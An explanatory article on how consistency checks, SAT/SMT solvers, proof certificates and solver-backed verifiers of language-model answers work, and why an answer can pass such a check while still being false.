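# Consistency checking and verification in automated reasoning systems

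## What consistency, validity and truth mean, and what a check can test

Automated reasoning, the use of computer programs to draw conclusions from given information, dates from the 1950s. In 1954 Martin Davis programmed a computer to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. Soon afterwards, a program named Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Such programs apply explicit rules. Large language models, which learn to continue text from huge collections of it, now answer many of the same questions in ordinary prose, without an explicit rule for each step. Both kinds of system can reach false conclusions, so people check them by running programs that look for contradictions or test every line of a proof, by questioning the system repeatedly, or by searching for documents that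 support the answer.

A conclusion can pass such a check and still be false. How this happens depends on the check, and explaining it requires distinguishing four terms that people often use interchangeably in everyday speech: consistent, valid, sound and true.

### An alibi that fits together

Police suspect a man of breaking into a house at nine on a Tuesday evening. He tells them that his car was at the garage, that his sister drove him to the cinema at eight, and that he sat there until half past ten. His statements are consistent with one another, but at least one of them is false, because he was in the house at nine.

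His statements are *consistent*, which means that they can all be true together. The Open Logic Project's *forall x*, a free textbook on logic, uses the term "jointly possible" for sentences that are all true in at least one case. That case need not be what actually happened that evening. If the man had also said that he never left home, his statements would be inconsistent and at least one of them would have to be false, though the inconsistency alone would not show which.

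An inference is *valid* if its conclusion must be true when its premises are. "I was in the cinema at nine; nobody in the cinema at nine was in the house at nine; so I was not in the house at nine" is valid, although its first premise and its conclusion are false here. An innocent man might argue that he was not in the house because his shoes are clean. His inference is invalid but its conclusion is true, so showing that an argument is invalid does not show that its conclusion is false.

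*Sound* has two uses. Philosophers mostly call an argument sound when it is valid and all its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this definition and adds in a closing note that logicians also apply the word to a whole system of rules. The second use is the helpful one for automated reasoning, where a proof system or checker is sound if it never accepts a false conclusion from true premises. A sound checker would pass the cinema argument even though the suspect supplied a false premise, because the checker guarantees only the step from premises to conclusion.

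Whether a statement is *true* depends on what happened that evening. Comparing the man's sentences with one another may expose a lie, but a camera at the cinema door can provide evidence of what happened that doesn't depend on his account.

### Arithmetic with a false axiom

Mathematics has the same gap between consistency and truth. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The axioms govern addition and multiplication and permit proof by induction, in which a property holds of every number if it holds of 0 and, whenever it holds of a number, it also holds of the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* defines such a formal system as consistent if it never derives both a statement and its negation. For PA, this is equivalent to the earlier definition, because a set of axioms from which no contradiction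 follows always has some interpretation that makes them all true.

Kurt Gödel found a way to code formulas and proofs as numbers. Under such a code, "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA)" becomes a sentence about numbers, so PA can express it. This sentence is called Con(PA) because it amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if PA is consistent, PA cannot prove Con(PA).

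Suppose we add to PA the axiom that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1, which is the negation of Con(PA). The consistency of the enlarged theory is an exercise in the online textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*. If the enlarged theory led to a contradiction, PA alone would refute the new axiom and so prove Con(PA), which Gödel's theorem rules out if PA is consistent. So if PA is consistent, then PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent is also consistent.

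Yet the theory proves a falsehood in one line, by citing its new axiom. It proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1, and it also proves, correctly, that 0 does not, that 1 does not, and so on for every particular number. The theory is still consistent because a proof can use only finitely many of these denials, and no finite set of them refutes the claim that such a number exists. Logicians call such a theory ω-inconsistent. Any interpretation that makes all its axioms true must contain extra objects beyond the ordinary numbers, and one of these counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1.

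A proof checker given the enlarged theory would correctly accept the one-line proof, because the conclusion follows from the axioms. The argument assumes that PA is consistent. Few mathematicians doubt this, and Gerhard Gentzen proved it in 1936, though he used a principle that PA itself cannot prove. A proof within PA would have been little evidence of its consistency anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent.

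### How a language model arrives at an answer

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. An answer produced this way is called a *sample*, and asking the same question again may produce a different one.

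A setting called temperature controls how much the samples vary. It raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Two candidate tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1 have 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5, and 67% and 33% at temperature 2. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew 64 samples from each model for each problem, by default at temperature 0.7, and used the share of right answers to measure how well the model could solve that problem.

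Many models write out reasoning steps before the final answer. They generate these steps token by token, just as they generate the answer, and each step affects everything after it, so an early mistake can carry through to the end. Zhou and colleagues describe cases in which a strong model overlooked a possibility near the start and then wrote an orderly solution that depended on the omission. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves, which exposed their errors. The strong model's wrong solutions, like the alibi, had no internal contradiction for a reader to catch.

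An *entailment model* is a program that can detect conflicts between pieces of prose. It takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Given "he was at the cinema from eight until half past ten", it should find that "he was out at nine" follows, that "he was at home at nine" conflicts, and that "he was alone" is left open. Developers usually train these models on pairs of sentences that people have labelled. The output describes only how the texts relate, not whether either is true, and it can be wrong about the relation.

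### What a check compares an answer with

The easiest way to check an answer is to compare it with other statements from the same system. One can repeat the question and count votes, ask a related question, or search a whole set of statements for a contradiction. These checks need no reference book or answer key, so they work for almost any question, but they miss any error that the system repeats. Having a second model read the solution often adds less than it seems to. Zhou and colleagues found that such models tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so the check becomes a comparison of two fallible answers. On their hard problems, the grader's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where it wrongly rejected the solution it was checking.

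Other checks compare an answer with formal rules. A solver is a program that decides whether logical constraints can all hold at once. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Passing such a check is strong evidence, but only about the formal statement. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) points out that the Lean kernel, the small program that makes the final check, does not certify that the statement captures the intended problem.

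A check can also compare a claim with outside evidence, such as a document, a database, a measurement, the result of running a program, or an answer key. For a claim about the world, this is the only comparison that uses something beyond the system's own words and rules. The evidence can also be wrong. In their survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11% of the reference solutions of HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of human judgements on single steps of mathematical solutions.

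Many working systems mix these comparisons. For example, a model may translate a paragraph into logic and pass the result to a solver. The solver applies formal rules, but the translation is itself model output.

### The two error rates of a verifier

A *verifier* is any procedure, program or model that accepts or rejects a proposed answer or proof. It can make two kinds of error, accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. Its *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Most authors call accepting a wrong answer a "false positive", but *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using one model to attack another's economic proofs, reverses the terms, using "false positive" for a needless objection and "false negative" for a missed flaw. What counts as a right answer also needs to be decided beforehand. If the aim is correct reasoning, accepting a correct final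 answer that rests on faulty steps is a false acceptance.

Neither error rate gives the chance that an accepted answer is right. That also depends on how many of the answers were right to begin with. Write p for that share, t for the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and f for its false acceptance rate. Bayes' rule then gives

P(right | accepted) = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

The numerator is the share of all answers that are right and accepted, and the denominator is the share that the verifier accepts. For example, suppose a verifier that accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones checks 1,000 answers.

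| Share of answers that are right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right | Rejected answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one in two | 475 | 50 | 90% | 95% |
| one in five | 190 | 80 | 70% | 99% |
| one in fifty | 19 | 98 | 16% | 99.9% |

The verifier is the same in every row. On hard questions, where right answers are rare, most of the answers it accepts are wrong, but its rejections are almost always correct. In the last row, 16% of accepted answers are right. That would rise only to 17% if the verifier accepted every right answer, but to 66% if it accepted 1% of wrong answers instead of 10%.

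Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, states the rule in odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, which is 9.5 for this verifier. Odds of one to four become 2.375 to one, a probability of about 70%. A single check can't raise the odds by more than this ratio, even if new answers are drawn until one passes.

Measured rates are often much worse than those in the example. Gupta and Joshi report that a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and rejected 16.2% of right ones. If one answer in five were right, only 38% of the answers it accepted would be right. A rule-based checker on the same problems accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. A low false acceptance rate is not enough to make a checker useful, because a checker that rejected everything would have a rate of zero. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19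 models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. The programs rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones.

One can also measure the share of certified answers that are correct directly, without the formula. *Theoria* (2026) tests a system that certifies some answers and declines to certify others, using 200 questions from a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. Of 105 certified answers, 96 (91%) matched the key under strict grading. All 105 passed when graders also accepted defensible differences of convention or interpretation. Of the declined answers, 42.5% were wrong, so a refusal to certify was weak evidence of error. The 91% figure depends on the mix of questions and answers, and a harder mix would lower it even if the system's error rates stayed the same.

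A judge's error rates may well change when the solutions come from a different model. Zhou and colleagues had one model, Qwen2.5-72B, judge mathematical solutions by others. It accepted 32% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. At 83%, the judge's acceptance can multiply the odds that a solution is right by at most 1.2, even if it never rejects a right one. The stronger model is right more often to begin with, which raises the odds that an accepted solution is right, but the judge's acceptance adds little to them.

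The share of right answers also varies between questions. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) notes that Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right in 27% of its attempts on average across 128 mathematics problems, but almost never solved 44 of them. With 27% in the formula, an answer accepted by the verifier in the table has a 78% chance of being right. For those 44 problems the true chance is close to zero, and there is no way to tell from the verdict which kind of problem it was.

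Using several verifiers in a row can help, and it helps a lot if their errors are independent given whether the answer is right. Their ratios then multiply, so in the one-in-fifty case the chance that an answer is right rises from 16% after passing one verifier like the one above to 65% after two and 95% after three. If the second verifier accepts exactly the same answers as the first, the chance stays at 16%. Language models make many *correlated errors*, which are mistakes that different samples or models tend to make on the same questions and in the same way. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 fooled at least six of eight models acting as judges.

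## How solvers find contradictions in a set of statements

Language models that check each other's work tend to miss the same errors. One way to avoid this is to test the models' statements for consistency with a solver, which follows fixed rules. The simplest solvers work on statements built from yes-or-no facts with "and", "or" and "not". A set of these statements is *satisfiable* if some choice of true and false for the facts makes every statement true. Deciding whether such a choice exists is called the satisfiability problem, or SAT.

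Take the burglary again. Let A stand for "the burglar came in by the front door", B for "the burglar came in by the back door" and C for "the alarm rang". The police believe four things:

1. A or B. (The burglar used one of the doors.)
2. not A or C. (If he used the front door, the alarm rang.)
3. not B or C. (If he used the back door, the alarm rang.)
4. not C. (The alarm did not ring.)

Each line is a *clause*, a list of possibilities joined by "or". "Not A or C" is false only when A is true and C is false, so it means the same as "if A, then C". Three facts can be true or false in eight combinations, and each combination makes at least one clause false. Checking all eight is easy, but every extra fact doubles the number of combinations, and 100 facts have more than 10^30.

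### Propagation, conflicts and learned clauses

Solvers avoid checking most of these combinations by working out which values are forced. Clause 4 forces C to be false. Clause 2 then forces A to be false, and clause 3 does the same for B. This chain of forced choices is called propagation. It ends in a conflict because clause 1 can no longer be true. The solver made no guesses, so the four clauses are unsatisfiable.

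Without clause 4, no variable's value is forced, so the solver has to guess. If it guesses that C is false, the same steps lead to the same conflict. It then undoes the guess and stores a *learned clause*, which here is just "C". This clause follows from the first three. The burglar used a door, and either door would have set off the alarm, so the alarm rang. With C true, the solver can guess that A is true, and all three clauses hold. It reports "satisfiable" and prints the assignment.

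In larger problems, a conflict often depends on only a few of the guesses. Suppose a solver has made a hundred guesses, and the third and fortieth together cause a conflict. The solver adds a clause forbidding that pair, so it never tries the pair again, and it can jump back past the guesses in between, which did not contribute to the conflict. No known method is fast on every formula, but this one solves many that are far too large for trial and error.

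SAT solvers know nothing about numbers. Suppose that one witness saw the suspect leave the cinema no earlier than 8:50, that the drive to the house takes at least 20 minutes, and that a neighbour saw him there by 9:00. A SAT solver would treat these as three unrelated facts and find no conflict. A solver for *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) combines a SAT solver with programs for arithmetic and other subjects. Counting in minutes after eight, and writing L for the time he left and H for the time he reached the house, the arithmetic program receives

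L ≥ 50, H ≥ L + 20, H ≤ 60

The first two statements imply H ≥ 70, which contradicts the third. The arithmetic program returns a new clause, "at least one of these three is false", and the SAT solver continues its search with that clause added. Other theories cover equality, the fixed-width integers computers use, and data structures.

### Why "unsatisfiable" needs a certificate

When a solver answers "satisfiable", it also prints values for the variables, and anyone can check the answer by substituting them into the clauses. An "unsatisfiable" answer comes with no such values, so the answer alone doesn't show whether the solver finished the search or skipped part of it by mistake.

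*Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) finds the largest n for which the numbers from 1 to n can be coloured with five colours so that no two numbers of one colour add up to a third of that colour. The two numbers may be the same. With two colours the limit is 4, with 1 and 4 in red and 2 and 3 in blue. The number 5 fits neither colour, because 1 + 4 = 5 and 2 + 3 = 5. With five colours the limit is 160. Listing each number's colour is enough to show that 160 is possible, but the proof that 161 is impossible takes up more than two petabytes, or two million gigabytes.

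A proof of this kind is called a refutation certificate. It lists clauses that the solver learned, in order, and ends with the empty clause, which offers no possibilities and so cannot be true. For the burglary, two lines are enough:

5. C (from clauses 2, 3 and 1)
6. the empty clause (from clauses 5 and 4)

To check line 5, a program assumes that C is false and applies the listed clauses in order. Clause 2 makes A false, clause 3 makes B false, and clause 1 is then false, so C must be true. For line 6, clause 5 requires C to be true and clause 4 requires it to be false. In the standard format, DRAT, the solver lists the clauses it derives but not the earlier clauses that justify them, so the checker has to search for those. A more detailed format, LRAT, includes them, so the checker can be a small and simple program.

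DRAT also allows a line that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, provided that adding it cannot make a satisfiable set unsatisfiable. In clauses 1 to 3, for example, the two doors are interchangeable. If there is a solution in which only B is true, swapping A and B gives another. A solver may therefore add "A or not B", which excludes the first solution and keeps the second. Szeider (2026) explains in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* why such proofs are still sound. Every added line keeps a satisfiable set satisfiable, and deleting a clause only removes a constraint. If the original formula had a solution, every later set would have one too, so none could contain the empty clause.

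Some certificates contain lines that the checker must accept without proof. *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025) reports exhaustive searches that added clauses as they ran to block parts of the search. These clauses do not follow from the formula, so the certificate marks them as trusted, and the final "unsatisfiable" result depends on the clauses being correct.

Checking can take longer than solving. For example, the positive whole numbers cannot be coloured in two colours so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² share a colour. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports that a solver needed 508 days of processor time to reproduce the proof of this result, and a checker needed 2,608 days to verify it. The certificate filled 175 terabytes, and 389 after conversion to a more detailed format. Szeider's program avoids this storage by checking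 a certificate while the solver is still writing it. It checked 174 terabytes for a geometry problem without saving any of it.

A certificate refutes the formula given to the solver. Someone must first translate the original question into clauses, and if they make a mistake, the certificate will be a correct proof about the wrong formula, as Szeider notes.

### False reports of a contradiction

Solvers sometimes give wrong answers in practice. *Certified MaxSAT Preprocessing* (2024) reports that even the best solvers for MaxSAT, a related optimisation problem, have repeatedly returned incorrect results in competitions. The field largely ended the same problem in SAT solvers by making certificates compulsory in the main track of its competitions.

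Other contests do not always require certificates. The organisers of the PB'26 competition (2026), for solvers that handle weighted sums of yes-or-no facts, warn that an "unsatisfiable" answer "is not reliable" in the tracks without certificates, because they can only check whether another solver found a solution. The winner of both main tracks wrote no certificates. The organisers' slides on the Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026) suggest that a solver can write certificates and still answer almost as many problems. One leading solver answered 393 of 492 problems without certificates and 392 with them, and 387 of the 392 still counted when the organisers accepted an "unsatisfiable" answer only with a verified certificate. In CHC-COMP (2026), another contest, the solvers disagreed on about 20 tasks, so some of their answers must have been wrong.

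Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found errors of this kind in five solvers. In one case, a set B had to contain only numbers from 0 to 3, B had to include 0, and the union of B with itself had to have four members. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets all three conditions, but z3, a widely used SMT solver, reported that no such set exists.

Philipp also found three certificate checkers that accepted false proofs. One of them, drat-trim, read numbers with a leading zero as base eight. Given the clauses "fact 8 is true" and "fact 10 is false", with the 10 written as 010, it read 010 as 8 and accepted a one-line proof of a contradiction that did not exist. Philipp's own checkers, written by AI agents, rejected all the bad certificates and have machine-checked proofs that they never accept a certificate for a satisfiable formula.

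Even these checkers accepted one proof that refuted the wrong set of statements. SMT solvers let a user add a statement temporarily and withdraw it later, but a new solver called Sundance ignored withdrawals. Given a list whose only contradiction involved a withdrawn statement, it reported "unsatisfiable" and produced a valid refutation that used that statement. Philipp's remedy is to have the checker read the original input itself and confirm that every statement in the refutation is still in force.

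### Which statement has to go

When a set of statements is unsatisfiable, a solver can often find a smaller subset that is also unsatisfiable, called an *unsatisfiable core*. A core is minimal if removing any one of its clauses makes the rest satisfiable. *Some thoughts about benchmarks for NMR* (2014) points out that verifying a claim of minimality requires checking both that the core is unsatisfiable and that removing any one clause makes it satisfiable, and that the organisers of a 2011 competition checked only that the core was unsatisfiable.

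The four burglary clauses form a minimal core. For each of them there is a course of events in which that clause is false and the other three are true:

| False clause | A | B | C | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A or B | false | false | false | He climbed in through a window. |
| 2. not A or C | true | false | false | He used the front door and its sensor failed. |
| 3. not B or C | false | true | false | He used the back door and its sensor failed. |
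| 4. not C | true | false | true | The alarm rang and the police were misinformed. |

For any clause in a minimal core, some assignment makes all the other clauses true. That assignment must make that one clause false, because no assignment satisfies the whole core. So at least one clause in the core is false, and any one of them could be the only false one.

A program that keeps working after it finds a contradiction must decide what to believe, because in classical logic contradictory premises prove every statement. Truth maintenance systems, which researchers developed in the 1970s, deal with this by recording why the program believes each statement. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes Jon Doyle's system, in which each record, called a justification, lists the statements the program must believe, and those it must not believe, for a conclusion to stand. For example, the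 program may believe that the front sensor was working as long as it has no reason to believe that the sensor was broken. Doyle used the term "assumption" for a belief that depends on the absence of another belief.

When Doyle's system finds a contradiction, it traces the justifications back to the assumptions behind it and gives one of them up. If it gives up the assumption that the front sensor was working, it adds a new justification: the burglar used a door, the back sensor was working and the alarm log is correct, so the front sensor was broken. It withdraws whatever depended on a working front sensor and keeps the rest. It could instead have concluded, by an equally valid inference, that the log was wrong.

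De Kleer's system can keep both possibilities open by labeling each statement with the sets of assumptions from which it follows. In this example, E stands for "he used a door", F for "the front sensor worked", K for "the back sensor worked", and L for "the log is correct". The label for "the alarm rang" contains the set {E, F, K}, and the label for "the alarm did not ring" contains {L}. These statements contradict each other, so the system stores {E, F, K, L} as a *nogood*, a set of assumptions that cannot all be true, and rules out any set that contains all four. The statement "he left the windows alone" depends only on E, so it holds in every remaining set that includes E. To check whether a statement holds under some choice of assumptions, the program only has to test whether that choice includes one of the sets in the statement's label.

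The records also save work. In one of de Kleer's examples, three unknowns can each be 0 or 1, and each value requires an expensive calculation. Testing all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 calculations. A program that always undoes its latest choice needs 14, but only six of them are necessary, one for each value of each unknown.

With several nogoods, some repairs give up less than others. Suppose a maintenance report, T, states that the front sensor was already broken on Monday and nobody had repaired it. Now F and T clash as well. Dropping F removes both clashes, while keeping F means dropping T and one of E, K and L. One can give each assumption a weight and look for the set with the lowest total weight that includes a member of every clashing set. This is called a minimum-weight hitting set. *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* (2024) describes optimisation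 programs that find such sets using unsatisfiable cores. If every assumption has a weight of one, the lowest-weight choice is to drop F. If F has a weight of three and the others one, it is to drop T and one of E, K and L, and those three options tie. The weights reflect someone's judgement of how reliable each source is, and if that judgement is wrong, the lowest-weight repair may discard a true statement.

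New evidence is a better guide. De Kleer had earlier written a program for finding faults in electronic circuits. It assumes that every component works, predicts the voltages, and compares them with measurements. A mismatch shows that some component in a certain group has failed, and the program then recommends the measurement that would reveal most about the components not yet ruled out as faulty. In the burglary, testing the front sensor would provide similar evidence.

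### Wrong facts that fit together

All of this starts from a contradiction. If the facts in a database are wrong but compatible, the solver finds nothing to report.

Suppose a patient weighs 48 kg, but a nurse reads 106 from a scale set to pounds and enters it in a field for kilograms. A doctor prescribes 900 mg a day of a drug whose daily limit is 10 mg per kilogram of body weight. The patient's true limit is 480 mg, but the hospital's software calculates it as 1,060 mg. The software then uses an SMT solver to check whether the dose could exceed the limit, given the recorded facts and rules. The solver correctly reports "unsatisfiable", meaning that it could not, and can supply a certificate for this result. The machine-checked proof that the dose is within the limit therefore relies on a false premise about the patient's weight.

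More records may not help. For example, the pharmacy's copy of the weight matches because it came from the same field. A rule that rejects impossible weights would accept 106 kg, since many adults weigh that much. If the patient is 1.65 m tall, the body-mass index is 39, which is high but not unusual enough to stop a prescription.

The error shows up when somebody weighs the patient again and gets 48 kg, which contradicts the record. The solver can now report a conflict between two assumptions, that the record is right and that the scale is right, but it has no basis for choosing between them. Putting a known 20 kg weight on the scale would test it. A weight of 106 pounds is about 48 kg, which would explain the number in the record.

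## Using solvers to check a language model's answers

In the hospital example, programmers had already written the dosing rules as formulas. But a chatbot's answer is prose, and so are most of the rules it should follow. Both have to be translated into logic before a solver can check the answer, and since 2023 researchers have mostly used language models to do this.

### One answer, from policy to verdict

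Suppose an employer has this policy: "Employees may take parental leave if they work full time, have been here for more than 12 months and have submitted form HR-101. Nobody else may take it." A model first chooses variables. F stands for "the employee works full time", M for the number of months she has been there, H for "she has submitted form HR-101" and E for "she may take parental leave". It then writes two rules:

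1. If F and M > 12 and H, then E.
2. If E, then F and M > 12 and H.

An employee asks a chatbot, "I work full time and I've been here for 18 months. Can I take parental leave?" The chatbot answers yes. A model translates this exchange into premises (F is true and M = 18) and a claim (E is true), using the same variables as the rules.

A program then runs the solver twice. The first run checks whether the rules, the premises and the opposite of the claim can all be true together. If they can't, the claim follows from the policy. The second run replaces the opposite of the claim with the claim itself. If these statements can't all be true together, the claim contradicts the policy.

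Both sets are satisfiable here, so the chatbot's answer is consistent with the policy but not implied by it. The solver's two assignments show that the missing fact is whether the employee has submitted the form. The claim is true if she has and false if she has not.

| What the employee reports | Can "yes" be wrong? | Can "yes" be right? | Verdict on "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| full time, 18 months | yes, without the form | yes, with the form | merely compatible |
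| full time, 18 months, form submitted | no | yes | follows |
| full time, 8 months, form submitted | yes | no | contradicts the policy |

The program also has to check that the premises are consistent with the rules. If they are not, the solver returns "unsatisfiable" for both runs, and the claim appears to be both proved and refuted.

### The first designs

In 2023, three groups published systems in which a language model translated questions into formulas and a solver did the deduction. The groups built these systems to answer questions, not to check existing answers, but their results show how the translation fails.

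*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 translate five sets of problems for a solver. The solver could run 99% of the translations of ProofWriter, a set of computer-generated puzzles, but only 32.6% of those from the US Law School Admission Test. Of the law-school translations that ran, 60% gave the right answer. When a translation failed to run, the system sent the solver's error message back to GPT-4 for repair. This raised the share of law-school translations that ran to 39.8%, but the accuracy of those that ran fell to 58.8%. Error messages can identify malformed formulas but not well-formed ones with the wrong meaning, such as one in which GPT-4 mixed up "above" and "below" and put Dan on the wrong side of Eve.

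*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used the solver to catch some mistakes in translating problems into formulas. If the formulas had no solution, or more than one, the system could decline to answer. For example, x = y + 1 and y = x + 1 cannot both hold, so a model that derives both from a solvable word problem must have mistranslated it. This check misses wrong translations that have exactly one solution. On arithmetic problems that call for several equations, the system got 69.4% right, compared with 46.5% when the same model reasoned in prose.

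*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) has a language model translate each problem into logic ten times, runs a theorem prover on each translation and returns the most common verdict. With GPT-4 on 182 problems written by experts, 93% of the system's "true" and "false" verdicts were right, compared with 81% when GPT-4 reasoned in prose. But the system identified only 60% of the conclusions that were true or false, compared with 75% for prose reasoning, and returned "uncertain" for many of the others. The translations often lost information and rarely added any. In one problem, any person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry has read *Walden*. The prover could not prove that Harry gained knowledge, because no premise stated that Harry is a person.

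### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

In August 2025 Amazon's cloud-computing company, AWS, made Automated Reasoning checks, a commercial service of this type, generally available. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and the published version of the paper (An, Bayless and colleagues) gives fuller measurements. Amazon's system translates a company's policy document once, so that staff can correct the rules before anyone uses them, whereas the 2023 systems translated the background rules again for every question.

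A solver can catch errors that language models miss when checking an answer. In one example, a park charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and tax adds 10%. Visitors can also buy one-dollar credits for 60 cents each, in batches of five, and use them to pay up to half the entry fee, but using credits reduces the senior discount to 25%. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit, and a chatbot says no. Two Claude models judged this answer correct because the visit costs $35.75 without credits and they concluded that credits would not help. The solver found that buying 15 credits lowers the total to $35.34, so "no" does not follow from the policy.

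To guard against bad translations, three language models separately translate each exchange, and the solver compares the results by meaning. It counts "M > 12" and "it is not the case that M ≤ 12" as agreement because each implies the other. By default, the service gives a verdict only if all three models agree, and otherwise it reports an ambiguous translation. Comparing the translations exposes mistakes that differ between models.

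Comparing the translations does not expose mistakes that all three share. Suppose the only description of M is "How long the employee has worked", which AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives as an example of a vague description. A full-time employee who has submitted the form says she has worked there for 14 weeks. If all three models write M = 14, the service assigns full confidence to the translation, and the solver proves that she may take leave. The three translations also rely on the same rules, so comparing them can't reveal a mistake in the rules.

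An and colleagues tested the system on questions about 59 policy documents. They used 377 right answers and 186 wrong ones, most of which they made by altering right answers, for example by removing a necessary condition or reversing the claim. They ran every case three times, with rules nobody had corrected by hand, and tested other checkers on the same cases. In the last column, "not accepted" covers both rejected and undecided answers.

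| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agree | 1.8% | 85.1% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 4.8% | 72.0% |
| Three language models as judges, all agree | 5.4% | 67.6% |
| Logic-LM | 5.9% | 81.4% |
| LINC | 0.2% | 93.4% |

With a single translation, the solver-backed check did about as well as the panel of judges, which used no solver. Requiring the three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also nearly halved the share of right answers that passed, from 28.0% to 14.9%. If the translations had failed independently, the expected number of wrong approvals would have been below one. Some of the ten may come from shared misreadings and some from faulty rules.

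An approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about 8 when three translations must agree, and by about 6 when only one translation is used. If only one answer in five were right, about 68% of the answers approved under the three-translation rule would be right. These figures are based on ten wrong approvals, and An and colleagues acknowledge that mechanically altered answers may not resemble the errors chatbots make.

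### What the 99% figure measures

AWS advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy" in its August 2025 announcement and "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses" in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). Neither page names a dataset. An and colleagues report a figure above 99%, but it is for what they call soundness, which is one minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals. Ten wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions give 99.4%. This measure differs from the soundness of a proof checker.

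A checker that approved nothing would get a perfect score on this measure, as it would on the false acceptance rate. If a chatbot were wrong only once in a hundred answers, a checker that approved everything would score 99%. Amazon's system classified only 42.4% of answers correctly, because it approved only 14.9% of the correct ones.

An and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that companies handling thousands of requests a day want to know how often a request will receive a wrong approval, and that these companies can send unapproved answers to a person or have the chatbot revise them. It is reasonable to want this figure, but it doesn't show how many wrong answers the check would stop.

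### Checking a chain of reasoning step by step

A final answer can follow from the rules even though the model's explanation for it is wrong. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks each step of the explanation. The system translates the steps into logic one at a time, and a solver tests whether each step contradicts or follows from what the system has already accepted. If it does neither, a language model looks for extra premises in the source text or in common sense. If the step follows once the system adds these premises, and the premises contradict nothing, the system accepts the step and the premises. Otherwise it marks the step as unsupported.

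In one example, the first step, taken from the question, is that Charlie was born in 2005. The second step is that he is at most 18 in 2023. This does not follow from his birth year alone, so a model supplies the missing premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth.

Feng and colleagues tested the system on explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their pass rates and accuracies imply the following shares, where "right" means that the final answer is correct.

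| Questions | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers not accepted | Right among all answers | Right among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 11% | 44% | 75.8% | 94.1% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 22% | 74% | 81.4% | 84.3% |
| SARA (tax law) | 10% | 84% | 80.0% | 87.0% |

Passing the solver's check is good evidence that an answer is right on the logic puzzles, where the text supplies nearly all the facts and rules. It is hardly any evidence on the biomedical questions, where it raises the chance that an answer is right by only three percentage points.

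The added premises explain much of both the benefit and the risk. Only 3.3% of the ProofWriter explanations passed without them, although all of those led to right answers, while 45.2% passed with them. But one unsupported premise can be enough to make a false conclusion follow. A model used to check the premises classified 87% of those attributed to the biomedical sources as supported by those sources, compared with 96% for the puzzles.

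*Prove What You Can* (2026) also checks reasoning in pieces. A language model proposes a tree of small derivations, and the system keeps only those that a theorem prover accepts. It can therefore keep a sound derivation even when the model makes a mistake elsewhere in the tree.

### Where the mistakes come from

A wrong translation can still give the right verdict. If a model writes M ≥ 12 where the leave policy requires M > 12, the verdict changes only for an employee who has been there for exactly 12 months. Tests that check only verdicts will probably miss the mistake. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a system for checking AI agents' actions against written policies, cites a program trained to detect such translations. Raza and Milic-Frayling, in *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, have a model invent concrete cases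 and use a solver to test the translation on them. They report near-perfect precision on a significant share of problems. Testing on invented cases would expose the mistake in the leave rule only if the model invented an employee with exactly 12 months' service.

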